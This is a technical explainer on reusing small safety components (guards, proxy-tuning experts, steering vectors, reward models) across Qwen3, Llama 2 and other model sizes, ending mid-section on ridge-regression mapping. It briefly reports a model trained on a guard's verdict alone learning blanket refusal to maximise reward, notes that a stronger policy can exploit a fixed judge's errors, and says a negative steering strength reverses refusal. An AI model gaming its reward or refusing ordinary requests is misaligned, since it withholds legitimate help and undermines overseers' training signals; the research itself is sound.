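# Reusing one small safety component across language models of different sizes

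## What the components are and what reuse means

A safety component is a separately trained part that developers attach to a language model, called the host model, to change or check its behaviour. Examples include a filter that flags dangerous requests and a model that scores answers during training. Components take effort to build and test, so developers want to know whether one built for a host of one size still works on a much larger or smaller host. The answer depends on where the component attaches and how much rework still counts as reuse.

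### Tokens, layers and families

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each its number. From the tokens so far, the model computes one raw score for every entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Ormerod (2026), in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, sets out the last step, in which the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

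P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds relative to any other token by about 2.7. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

A language model turns incoming tokens into logits through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, called activations, and adds an adjustment to it. The length of the list is the model's width. The adjustments depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers learned during training. A "4B" model has about four billion of them. Pretraining first sets the weights by next-token prediction over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to teach a behaviour such as following instructions or declining harmful requests.

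Developers tend to release models in families of several sizes at once, usually with one tokenizer and similar training data. Qwen (2025), the model team at Alibaba, describes such a family in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. It has six dense models (dense means that every parameter takes part in processing every token), from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which share a tokenizer and a pretraining corpus of about 36 trillion tokens. Qwen trained the five smaller dense models partly by distillation, which here means adjusting their logits to match those of a larger Qwen3 model. Because of this training, a component may appear to transfer better between Qwen3 models than it would between models trained without distillation.

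The table below gives the dimensions of five Qwen3 models. The widths come from *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) and *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026).

| Model | Layers | Width | Vocabulary entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 1,024 | 151,936 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 151,936 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 2,560 | 151,936 |
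| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 151,936 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 5,120 | 151,936 |

In older model families too, width grows with size while the vocabulary usually stays the same. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 50,272 vocabulary entries for Meta's OPT models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is a small exception, with 151,936 entries in the sizes up to 3B and 152,064 from 7B upwards, so a developer who wants to combine logits from a model in each group has to trim the longer list first.

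### Where each component attaches

A guard classifier takes a user's prompt or a model's answer as input and outputs a label. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes a typical one, a language model fine-tuned on more than 1.19 million samples. It receives a written safety policy together with the dialogue and generates a verdict of safe, unsafe or controversial, where "controversial" covers content on which reasonable policies differ. Such a guard needs only the host model's text, so it can be used with a host of any size from any maker, even if the host's weights are secret.

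The streaming version of Qwen3Guard is slightly harder to reuse. It checks an answer token by token as the answer is generated, and it takes token numbers as input. In the model card for the 8B version, Qwen recommends it for hosts that share Qwen3's tokenizer. Developers can still use it with other hosts, but they must convert the text into Qwen3's tokens as it is generated.

A decoding expert is a small fine-tuned model that runs beside the host and uses its logits, or next-token scores, to shift the host's logits at every step. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called proxy-tuning, in which the shift equals the small model's logits after tuning minus its logits before tuning. The expert and host must share a vocabulary, because adding their logits makes sense only if entry 5,000, for example, stands for the same token in both, but they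 need not belong to the same family. The developer needs access to the host's logits but never changes its weights.

A steering vector attaches to the activations. To make one, a researcher runs two sets of prompts through a model, for instance harmful requests and benign ones, and records the activations at one layer. The average for one set minus the average for the other gives a direction v that corresponds to the contrast, in this case roughly "refuse" against "comply". During generation the researcher adds that direction to the activations h at the same layer:

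h′ = h + α · v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ gives a vector of length one, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the behaviour the other way.

A vector from one model cannot be added directly to the activations of a model with a different width. For example, the Gemma-2 models used in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) have a width of 2,304 at 2B and 3,584 at 9B, so their vectors have different lengths. Equal width is not enough either. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) point out that directions from two models are not comparable when the models use different bases, meaning that the same position in the vector stands for different things. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B both have a width of 2,560, according to *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module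 by Module*. A vector from one could be added to the other without an error message, but there is no reason to expect it to have the same effect. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a host's activations instead of its text, have the same problem.

A reward model attaches to the training signal. Developers usually train it on records of which answers people preferred, and it then scores new answers. They use those scores to adjust another model, the policy, so that its answers score higher. More simply, they can have a finished model write several answers and keep the one with the best score. Either way, the reward model needs only answers to score, so it requires as little from the host as a guard does.

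The same weights can serve as a filter or as a reward model, with very different consequences. Qwen used the 4B guard's "safe" verdict as the only reward for training Qwen3-4B, then tested the result on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. With written-out reasoning turned off, the share of safe responses rose from 64.7 to 100 percent, as measured by WildGuard, an independent guard, but refusals also rose from 12.9 to 96.6 percent. When Qwen switched to a reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, 98.1 percent of responses were safe and refusals were 5.3 percent. Unlike a filter, which has to be right about whatever text arrives, a reward model has to be right about text that training has pushed towards a high score, and blanket refusal was the easiest way to get one.

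Compatibility only means that the component runs. A 0.6B guard can process the output of a host several hundred times its size and still miss dangerous content. Whether it does has to be tested and can't be determined from the list of technical requirements.

### Three grades of reuse

Authors use "transfer" for at least three procedures, and much of the disagreement about whether components transfer comes from mixing them up.

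The strictest form of reuse is to attach the component unchanged, with the same weights running beside a large host model as beside a small one. Guards and reward models allow this, as do decoding experts that share a vocabulary with the host.

A component can also be reused after a small refit. It keeps what it has learned, and the developer fits a small connecting piece for the new host model. For steering vectors, Bello and colleagues fit an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) that estimates the large model's activations from the small model's. For models that have had only pretraining, the fit uses ten million tokens of ordinary text, far fewer than the trillions used in pretraining. Kim and Han use less data. They run 300 fixed prompts, none of them labelled for the behaviour in question, through the new model and use the resulting activations as reference points to rebuild the direction.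 Their models come from different families but are similar in size, so their work is evidence about how much a refit requires but doesn't test the effect of scale.

Refitting a component can require only a few new numbers. *SafeGene* (2026) describes an adapter, a reusable set of weight changes that restores lost safety behaviour. The adapter needs only one new coefficient per layer for each target model, but the targets are task-tuned models of compatible architecture, not models of other sizes. For a guard, refitting may mean setting a threshold. For example, a developer who deploys Qwen3Guard decides whether content labelled "controversial" counts as unsafe.

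Sometimes little more than a setting is reused across model sizes. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) takes a safety patch first studied on models of one to two billion parameters and applies a single configuration of it to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, with a strength of 0.4 chosen on a small probe set. On fine-tuned derivatives of the Llama model, safety scores rose by an average of 1.3 points and general capability by 1.6. On derivatives of the larger Qwen model, safety rose by 5.6 points but general capability fell by 2.5. These different results are a reason to doubt that a strength chosen once will suit every size.

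Finally, some authors use "transfer" for cases where developers retrain the component for each host. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, a guard for streaming text, and reports its transfer from Llama 3 models to Gemma and Qwen models. The researchers reuse the training labels, which they convert from token positions into stretches of text, but train a new guard on each new model. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a small model that acquired safe behaviour during pretraining serves as the teacher for a larger one, whose own weights change during training. Both methods are sensible, but neither is evidence that a small component works on a large host, because neither leaves a small component attached to a host.

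How much of an earlier safety audit still applies depends on the grade of reuse. If the component is unchanged, the audit still covers the weights in use, although the text or activations reaching them may be new. After a refit, someone also has to test the fitted map or the chosen strength. After retraining, the weights are different, so the audit supports confidence only in the training recipe.

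### Measuring how much survives

For components that stand in for fine-tuning, the usual yardstick is the gap closed, which Liu and colleagues define from three scores on the same test:

gap closed = (host with component − untuned host) / (directly tuned host − untuned host)

In an invented example, an untuned host model declines 40 percent of a set of harmful requests, and the same host declines 90 percent after direct fine-tuning. With a small component attached and no fine-tuning, the host declines 80 percent. The component therefore closes (80 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.8, or 80 percent, of the gap between the untuned and fine-tuned host.

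The ratio misleads when the denominator is small. If direct tuning had raised the host only from 88 to 90 percent, a component that reached 91 would have closed 150 percent of the gap while beating direct tuning by one point. A small denominator probably explains why *Safety Direction Adapter* reports a recovery ratio of more than 200 percent for safety on the Qwen3.5-27B models, where the gain was 5.6 points. The raw scores therefore belong next to the ratio. Computing the ratio also requires tuning the large host directly, which reuse is supposed to avoid, so researchers can compute it on test cases but not on the hosts for which reuse would save the most.

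Guards and reward models have no directly tuned host to compare with, so researchers grade them on how often their verdicts or preferences are right. A related ratio, performance gap recovered, uses a weak supervisor's score in place of the untuned host's and is used in research on weak models that train stronger ones.

### Why developers want reuse

The most obvious reason to reuse a safety component is to avoid repeating the work of making each model safe. Qwen3 comes in eight sizes, counting two models that activate only part of their parameters for each token, and other developers fine-tune such models further. Ordinary fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, as *Can Native Safety Travel?* notes, so the safety work has to be repeated for every derivative. The paper proposes acquiring safety once and reusing it across models.

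Closed weights are another motive for reuse. Liu and colleagues observe that an outsider cannot tune a model directly when its owner keeps the weights private. Reuse helps the outsider only at some attachment points. An outsider can always filter the model's text or pick the best of several answers with a reward model, and can shift its logits if the owner exposes them. Only the owner can steer the model, which requires access to its activations, or train it against a reward model, which requires changing its weights.

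Reuse is also appealing because a safety team can examine one component thoroughly and then use it across a whole family of models. A small component is easier to test exhaustively than a large model. But this argument holds in full only for components that developers attach unchanged.

The views on whether reuse works are interpretations of the evidence, and one researcher can hold several of them. The case for decoding experts is that what fine-tuning teaches a small model is largely independent of its size, so a larger model can use it too. The case for steering vectors is that models with shared training represent the same concepts in related ways, so reuse only requires fitting a map between them. The case for guards is that harmful text is harmful whatever the size of the model that wrote it. The main case against reuse concerns reward models, and it holds that a stronger policy will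 find the errors of a fixed judge, so the judge has to grow along with the model it trains. These views differ on whether a small component can detect when an input is beyond its ability, and on whether shared training matters more than similar size.

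## Decoding experts: carrying a small model's tuning to a larger one

Decoding experts are based on the assumption that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and most of its skills, while fine-tuning mainly changes which of them appear in its answers. If so, the effect of fine-tuning should depend little on the model's size, and the shift it causes in a small model's logits should also work for an untuned large model. Experiments support this much better for how a model responds, such as declining to continue a hateful text, than for its skill in arithmetic or programming.

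### From toxic comments to general tuning

The formula dates from 2021, when Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used it to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. They fine-tuned one GPT-2 model on about 1.4 million harmless online comments (the expert) and another on about 160,000 toxic ones (the anti-expert). At every step they added the difference between the two to the host's logits:

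z′ = z_host + α · (z_expert − z_anti-expert)

A token's score rises if the expert scores it higher than the anti-expert does, and α sets the strength of this adjustment. The researchers first limited the candidates to the host's most probable tokens, so the experts could reorder plausible continuations but couldn't introduce implausible ones.

They then generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. Without steering, 52.0 percent of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Experts as large as the host, GPT-2 Large, cut this to 12.8 percent. The smallest experts did about as well, at 11.8 percent, but damaged fluency more. On GPT-3 Ada, the figure fell from 51.5 to 11.1 percent, even though the researchers could reach the model only through OpenAI's interface, which exposed the 100 highest-scoring tokens at each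 step. The improvement was smaller in human ratings. Raters judged the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's only ten percentage points more often than they judged it more toxic.

Both small models in DExperts were trained with one attribute in mind, toxicity. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, replaced the toxic anti-expert with the small model as it was before tuning. The difference between the two small models then captures everything that tuning changed. They named the method emulated fine-tuning and used it to study which abilities come from which stage of training. Alisa Liu, who also led DExperts, and colleagues (2024) applied the same formula under the name proxy-tuning. Their practical aim was to replace the tuning of a large model and to measure on standard tests how much performance was lost.

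Emulated fine-tuning can add the shift from a small pair to a large untuned host, or the shift from a large pair to a small host. Mitchell and colleagues tested both combinations in three model families, with small models of 7B and large ones of up to 180B, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. A large host with a small pair achieved nearly 70 percent of the improvement in factual accuracy from the small tuned model to the large tuned one, but a smaller share of the improvement in helpfulness. A small host with a large pair did more for helpfulness. These results only partly support the view that tuning is separable from scale. Knowledge came mostly from pretraining, as that view predicts, but some of a large chat model's helpfulness came from tuning it at large scale, which a small pair could not supply.

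### Why the difference acts as a reward

Mitchell and colleagues justify the formula by treating fine-tuning as an optimisation with a penalty. The tuned model π is the one that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a complete answer and r is the reward for that answer. The model before tuning is π_ref. The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from it, and β is the price of moving. This problem has a known solution:

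π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the ranking of answers depends only on the log-ratio of the tuned model's probability to the untuned model's. An answer that tuning made ten times as likely has a higher implicit reward than one that tuning made twice as likely. This holds even if the developers didn't use a reward model, because every tuned model is the optimum for some reward under this objective.

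Now suppose that the large host should follow the same reward. Substituting the small pair's log-ratio into the solution makes β cancel:

π_target(y|x) ∝ π_large(y|x) · π_small-tuned(y|x) / π_small-untuned(y|x)

For a single token, taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. A token's log-probability differs from its logit only by a constant that all tokens share, and adding such a constant doesn't change the softmax output. This gives the proxy-tuning rule, which adds the tuned small model's logits to the host's and subtracts the untuned small model's.

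This argument relies on an approximation, because the product above applies to complete answers but a system has to choose tokens one at a time. An exact per-token rule would also weight each candidate token by how well the host's possible continuations after it would score under the small pair's reward. That weight would equal 1 for every token if the host and the untuned small model were the same model. With a larger host the weight varies, but the method omits it because computing it would mean summing over every possible continuation. The derivation therefore makes the method reasonable but doesn't guarantee that a steered host will match a directly tuned one. It also doesn't show that developers would want a 70B model to follow the reward implicit in a 7B model's tuning.

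### A two-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer. A small model gives them logits of 0.5 and 2.5 before safety tuning, and 3.0 and 1.0 after it. The offset is therefore +2.5 for the refusal token and −1.5 for the compliance token.

A larger host gives the two tokens logits of 1 and 3, so it refuses with probability e¹/(e¹ + e³), or 12 percent. Adding the offset changes the logits to 3.5 and 1.5, and the probability of refusal rises to 88 percent.

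Another host has logits of 0 and 6, so its refusal probability is 0.2 percent. The same offset changes its logits to 2.5 and 4.5, which raises that probability to only 12 percent. In both hosts the offset multiplies the odds of refusal by e⁴, or about 55, which is enough to reverse a lead of two points but not a lead of six.

Doubling α would bring the second host to 88 percent too, but it would also double every other change the small pair makes, including unwanted ones. Liu and colleagues measured this trade-off on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. As they raised α from 0.2 to 2.0, the share of truthful answers kept rising, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. They suggest stronger tuning made the model decline to answer more often.

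The small pair computes a new offset at every token, and the offset is large wherever tuning changed the small model a lot. Liu and colleagues also trained a 7B expert on solutions to school maths problems that put four hash marks before the final answer, a format an untuned model would hardly ever produce. With this expert attached, 13B and 70B hosts used the format in more than 99.7 percent of their answers. Consistent tuning of the small model can thus overcome even a very large lead that the host gives to other tokens. The method is weak on prompts where tuning barely changed the small model and the large host strongly favours the harmful continuation.

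### What a 7B pair did for Llama 2

The main proxy-tuning experiment used Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Liu and colleagues took the difference between the 7B chat model and the untuned 7B model and added it to the untuned 13B and 70B models. Averaged over five tests, this closed 91 percent of the gap between the untuned model and Meta's chat model at 13B, and 88 percent at 70B. The scores behind these averages vary widely. In the table, lower is better for toxicity and higher is better for everything else. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

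| Test | 7B chat alone | 70B untuned | 70B steered | 70B chat | Gap closed, 70B | Gap closed, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations (ToxiGen) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction following (AlpacaFarm) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 95% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | 105% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 82% |
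| Arithmetic word problems (GSM) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 77% |

The steered host beat Meta's chat model on the written TruthfulQA answers, which raises the 70B average. The other four tests average 79 percent. Moving from the 13B host to the 70B host made no difference to toxicity and little to instruction following, but the share of the gap closed fell by 17 percentage points on multiple choice and by 24 on arithmetic.

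The toxicity result is the one most relevant to safety. The larger models steered by the small pair scored zero, as did the 7B chat model on its own and both of the larger chat models. Because every tuned system got the best possible score, the test can show that the small pair's safety tuning carried over, but not whether the transfer gets weaker as the host grows.

Using the untuned model as the baseline also makes the method look better. An untuned Llama 2 barely answers instructions, so almost any tuning closes much of the gap. The "performance gap recovered" metric instead starts from the score of the 7B chat model, which a developer who has it could simply deploy on its own. By that metric, the steered 70B host recovered 70 percent of the gap between the 7B and 70B chat models in instruction following, but only 31 percent in arithmetic and 27 percent in multiple choice.

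Liu and colleagues suggest that the steered host did well on written answers because direct tuning can damage a model's knowledge, while steering leaves the weights alone. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the steered host scored nine points below the directly tuned model on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Style probably accounts for part of the difference. In the steered 13B host's answers, the tokens whose probability rose most tended to appear in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth", which is how a good answer to a TruthfulQA question begins.

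Other measurements on the 13B host also fit the idea that tuning changes style and approach more than facts. Steering changed the host's top-ranked token at only 14 to 25 percent of positions, depending on the test, and most often near the start of an answer. In arithmetic, it raised the chosen token's probability by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 to the right, where only one result is correct.

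The arithmetic result may have been weak because the offset could not reverse the 70B host's leads, or because the 7B chat model had little to pass on. A further experiment favours the second explanation. When Liu and colleagues trained the 7B expert on arithmetic problems, the steered 70B host scored 53.9, slightly above Meta's 70B chat model but well short of the 67.9 that a 70B model reached when trained directly on the same problems. On trivia questions, a specialised 7B expert brought the 70B host to 62.7, almost level with direct tuning at 63.1.

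### Code, where the expert did better alone

Programming is the clearest failure. The expert was CodeLlama-7B-Python, a version of Llama 2 7B with extensive further training on code. It scored 68.9 alone on CodexEval, a set of short Python tasks. Steering raised the 13B host from 33.7 to 65.7, a large gain, but the three-model combination still scored below the 7B expert alone. The steered 70B host reached 70.7, compared with 89.2 for a 70B model with the code training. On a second test, which used data-science problems, both steered hosts scored below the 7B expert.

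Regrouping the formula helps to explain this:

z′ = z_small-tuned + (z_large-untuned − z_small-untuned)

The expression in brackets is what extra pretraining contributes, and the steered system adds it to the small expert. Liu and colleagues suspect that further general pretraining is of little use to a model already specialised in code. CodeLlama's training was also closer to a second round of pretraining than to a change in style, so it doesn't fit well with the assumption that knowledge comes from the host.

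Safety behaviours may also differ in how much knowledge they need. Refusing an openly hateful request takes little, but recognising a dangerous chemistry question in technical language takes a lot, and a small expert that fails to recognise it provides no useful shift.

### Newer models and wider size ratios

Most later tests of the formula concern mathematical reasoning, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, which is expensive for large models. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, proposed that such training changes only a few tokens, such as those that begin a check or a fresh attempt. They fed 50 solutions written by a tuned 32B model, token by token, to untuned models of 7B, 14B and 32B. At more than 95 percent of positions, the untuned model's first choice matched the tuned model's token.

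This is weaker evidence for size-independence than it looks, because most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict. The important question is whether small and large models change in the same way at the few remaining positions, and steering tests that directly. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, a 14B pair closed 95 percent of the gap between the untuned Qwen2.5-32B and its directly tuned version, a 7B pair closed 82 percent, and a 1.5B pair closed 40 percent. The 1.5B figure is probably too low, since that model had been tuned with a different prompt format. On the harder AIME 2024 competition problems, the three pairs closed 62, 54 and 38 percent.

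The host's size also mattered. The same 7B pair closed a larger share of the gap for a 14B host than for a 32B host on five of six tests. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that too large a difference in ability between the host and the pair may hinder transfer. These results are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the view, that tuning produces the same shift at every size. They fit a weaker form, that small and large models change in similar directions but a larger model's own tuning contains more than a small model's.

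Some experiments use a wider size ratio but have no directly tuned host for comparison. Ouyang and colleagues added the shift from an 8B pair to Llama-3.1-70B, which raised the larger model's score from 56.1 to 82.2 on school maths problems but only from 26.2 to 33.1 on MATH500. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025), a 1.5B reasoning model guides Qwen2.5-32B, which is 21 times its size, and raises the host's accuracy by an average of 26 percent over four sets of maths problems. *ProxyThinker* (2025) applies the same difference to models that answer questions about images, and *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) extends proxy-tuning to a host with a different tokenizer.

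A small expert can improve a larger model even when the expert is much less accurate. Liu and colleagues gave a 7B model extra training on news articles and used the resulting shift in its predictions to steer GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about recent events. The 7B expert answered 37.2 percent correctly by itself, while GPT-3.5 improved from 54.2 to 56.5 percent. GPT-3.5 was available only through OpenAI's interface, which returned scores for only the top five tokens and could not continue a partial answer, so the method worked only for single-letter answers.

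### Reward models that score the next token

A developer can also train a small model to guide generation directly, without taking the difference between two models. An ordinary reward model is not suited to this because it grades finished answers and has had no training on fragments. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, instead train what they call an autoregressive reward model. It has the form of a language model, and its reward for an answer is the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens:

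r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. Training uses pairs of answers in which people preferred one, and adjusts the model to give the preferred answer the higher sum. During generation, the system adds the reward model's log-probabilities, scaled by 1/β, to the host's, so it needs one small model instead of two. Xu and colleagues prove that a sum of log-probabilities can rank the answers to each prompt in the same order as any reward function, but they don't prove that training will find such a sum.

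They trained a 7B reward model and attached it unchanged to Tulu 2 hosts of 7B, 13B and 70B. They compared each steered host with a version of the same host tuned directly on the same kind of preference data. When judged on general answer quality, the steered host beat the directly tuned one at 7B and nearly matched it at 13B. At 70B it recovered a little over 70 percent of the gap. The benefit shrinks as the host grows, as it did with Llama 2.

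Such guides let an operator choose a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness while the model is running. Xu and colleagues trained a separate 7B reward model for each aim and used both to steer a 65B host, adjusting the weight on each. Mitchell and colleagues had earlier done much the same with two tuned 7B models. Replacing their 7B host with a 70B one gave more helpful answers at the same rate of harmful ones.

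Training on partial answers is essential. ARGS, an earlier method, uses an ordinary reward model to score the unfinished text at each step. When Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried it on Llama-3-70B in *Well Begun is Half Done*, the share of answers that beat reference answers fell from 47.0 to 25.1 percent for harmlessness and from 73.0 to 36.6 percent for helpfulness. Xu and colleagues saw ARGS produce gibberish as answers grew longer. A reward model that passed a careful audit as a grader of finished answers can therefore do harm when someone uses the same weights to guide decoding. Song and colleagues had much better results with a method that adds no scores. A 3B model writes the opening of the answer and the host continues it, which raised the harmlessness rate to 98.2 percent.

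Guides smaller than their hosts also work in newer and more varied models. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a 1.5B reward model to reduce invented details in image descriptions from hosts of 7B to 27.5B. Training the guide took 0.4 hours, compared with 6.8 to 16.4 hours for methods that tune a 7B host directly.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested value models, which read an unfinished answer and predict the reward the finished answer will earn. The value model scores the text that each of the host's ten most probable next tokens would produce, and the system multiplies each token's probability by exp(β · value). A 4B value model guided Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and a 3B one guided Llama-3.1-8B. Both improved the hosts' scores for harmlessness, helpfulness and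 honesty, often with guidance at only a minority of tokens. The size differences were modest, with each host at most 3.5 times as large as its value model. The reward model that graded the results comes from the same series as the one that supplied the training signal, which could inflate the scores, although grading by GPT-4o showed the same general pattern in a subset of the tests.

### The same rule in image and video models

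If the argument about implicit rewards is sound, it should also apply outside language. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, tested it on flow models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and moving it towards an image in small steps. At each step the network outputs a velocity v, meaning the direction and size of the move. Their method, AlignGraft, changes the large model's velocity by the difference between a small model's velocities after and before tuning:

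v′ = v_large + w · (v_small-tuned − v_small-untuned)

Xie and colleagues prove that, at any given noise level, this velocity corresponds exactly to reweighting the large model's images by the small pair's probability ratio. The method still makes two approximations. It reweights the images at each noise level separately, which is standard but does not necessarily give the same result as reweighting the finished images. It also uses the small pair's estimate of how a half-finished image will turn out in place of the large model's, which is reasonable only where the small and large models produce similar intermediate images.

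A 2.5B pair from Stable Diffusion 3.5, tuned to put the right objects in the right places, raised the 8B model's score on a test of that skill from 0.68 to 0.90, slightly below the tuned 2.5B model's 0.93. With a pair tuned on human preferences, the steered 8B model scored higher than the tuned small model on three of four measures of appeal. In video, a 1.3B pair raised a 14B model's preference score from 0.229 to 0.284, slightly above the tuned 1.3B model's 0.278. None of these tests included a directly tuned large model, so they don't show how much of the gain from direct tuning this method recovers. The rewards covered composition, legible lettering and taste, so the results are evidence about the mechanism, not about safety.

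In the experiments, the score on five of six measures rose with the strength w, reached a broad peak and then fell. Most of the peaks lay between 2 and 4, well above proxy-tuning's default of 1. The best value differed between rewards, so a developer who reuses a pair for a new purpose has to choose the strength again.

### What the extra models cost to run

A proxy-tuned system runs three models to produce each token. Liu and colleagues found that it took about 2.4 times as long as a directly tuned model of the same size with a 13B host, and 1.5 times as long with a 70B host. A 512-token answer from the 70B system took 88 seconds instead of 56. Their code ran the three models one after another. A trial version that ran them in parallel took about as long as a single tuned model, but used three processors instead of one.

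Mitchell and colleagues sped up decoding by having the small tuned model draft several tokens at a time, which the two untuned models then check together. This technique, called speculative decoding, leaves the output unchanged. It works well here because the small tuned model and the steered host usually choose the same token. With drafts of eight tokens, a Llama 2 system with a 70B host went from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second on one set of questions. The 70B chat model produced 9.3 tokens per second without drafting, although it could use the same technique.

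Guides that score candidates one by one can require far more compute. Hu and colleagues estimate that steering every token with a value model as large as the host takes about ten times as much compute as normal generation. This is one reason to use a smaller guide or apply it less often. An autoregressive reward model scores the whole vocabulary in one pass. With a 7B host and a 7B guide of this kind, Xu and colleagues generated 128 tokens in 7.3 seconds, compared with 130.5 seconds for a method that writes out a short continuation for every candidate.

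Steering with a pair of 7B models adds 14 billion parameters, which is a fifth of a 70B host but more than the whole of a 13B one. The relative overhead is therefore smallest when the host is much larger than the guide, but steering also tends to recover the smallest share of the benefit of direct tuning in those cases. The extra computation recurs with every token, whereas a developer tunes the model once. For a heavily used model whose weights are available, direct tuning may well take less computation overall. Steering makes more sense when the weights are private or when the desired behaviour changes too often to justify tuning a large model each time.

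## Steering vectors: mapping a direction from a small model to a larger one

A steering vector takes almost no compute to use, unlike a decoding expert, which has to run beside its host for every token. A developer computes the vector once and then adds the same list of numbers to the host's activations each time. Moving the vector to a model of a different size is harder, because the two models' activations usually differ in width. The case for reuse rests on the idea that models with shared training represent the same concepts in spaces related by an affine map, which would make the translation fairly simple. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support this for several behaviours, including refusal, but how well a vector works after the move depends heavily on the text that researchers use to fit the map.

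### Why an affine map might exist

Bello and colleagues call the idea the linear representation transferability hypothesis. It applies to two models that share a tokenizer and training data. It holds that, for some layer of each model,

h_large(x) ≈ M · h_small(x) + c

for any text x similar to the training data. M is a matrix, c is a constant vector, and both stay the same for every text.

The reasoning starts from features, which are patterns that a model has learned to represent, such as "this is French" or "this request is dangerous". Two models trained on the same data should learn many of the same features. Suppose that the features present in a text define a point z in one large space, and that each model stores a compressed copy of it:

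h_small = P_small · z + b_small

h_large = P_large · z + b_large

If z can be recovered from the small model's copy, one matrix can undo the small model's compression and another can apply the large model's. Their product is M. In support, Bello and colleagues took lists of features that other researchers had extracted from Gemma-2 2B and 9B. A linear map turned one list into the other with far less error than it did for random lists of the same size.

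Any linear map M from Gemma-2 2B to the 9B model can only produce vectors in a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions, while the 9B model's full space has 3,584. If the larger model represents a concept as a direction outside that subspace, M can't map any vector from the smaller model exactly onto it.

Model stitching gives a sense of how much information is lost when activations are mapped between models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran text through the early layers of one model, translated the activations with an affine map, and used the later layers of another model to finish the prediction. On web text, Gemma-2 9B normally has a prediction loss of 2.36 and the 2B model 2.52 (lower is better). Feeding the 2B model's activations into the 9B model's later layers gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone.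 The reverse gave 2.73. An affine map therefore preserves much of the content, but not enough for the larger model to work normally. Steering requires less, since the map has to preserve only one direction.

Some directions transfer better than others. In a pair of GPT-2 models, Chen and colleagues found that features for sentence structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Most safety concepts concern meaning, so the successful transfer of one is little evidence that another will transfer.

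### From the small model's vector to the large model's

The developer starts with a steering vector from the small model, computed as a difference of means. To fit the map, the developer collects separate data by running the same text through both models and recording the activations at one layer in each. Every token provides a pair of activations if the models share a tokenizer; otherwise, the developer can use the last token of each prompt.

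The two layers usually sit at the same relative depth, because early, middle and late layers have different functions. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) paired layer 20 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B with layer 26 of 36 in the 8B model and layer 67 of 94 in the 235B model. Chen and colleagues instead picked the layer whose activations correlated best with the small model's. This paired layer 20 of 26 in Gemma-2 2B with layer 33 of 42 in the 9B model, at almost the same relative depth.

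The usual fit is least squares with a penalty, known as ridge regression. It chooses M and c to minimise

Σ ‖M · h_small + c − h_large‖² + λ‖M‖²

where the sum runs over all the pairs and λ discourages large entries in M. For the two Gemma models, M has about 8.3 million entries. The procedure needs no labels for the behaviour in question.

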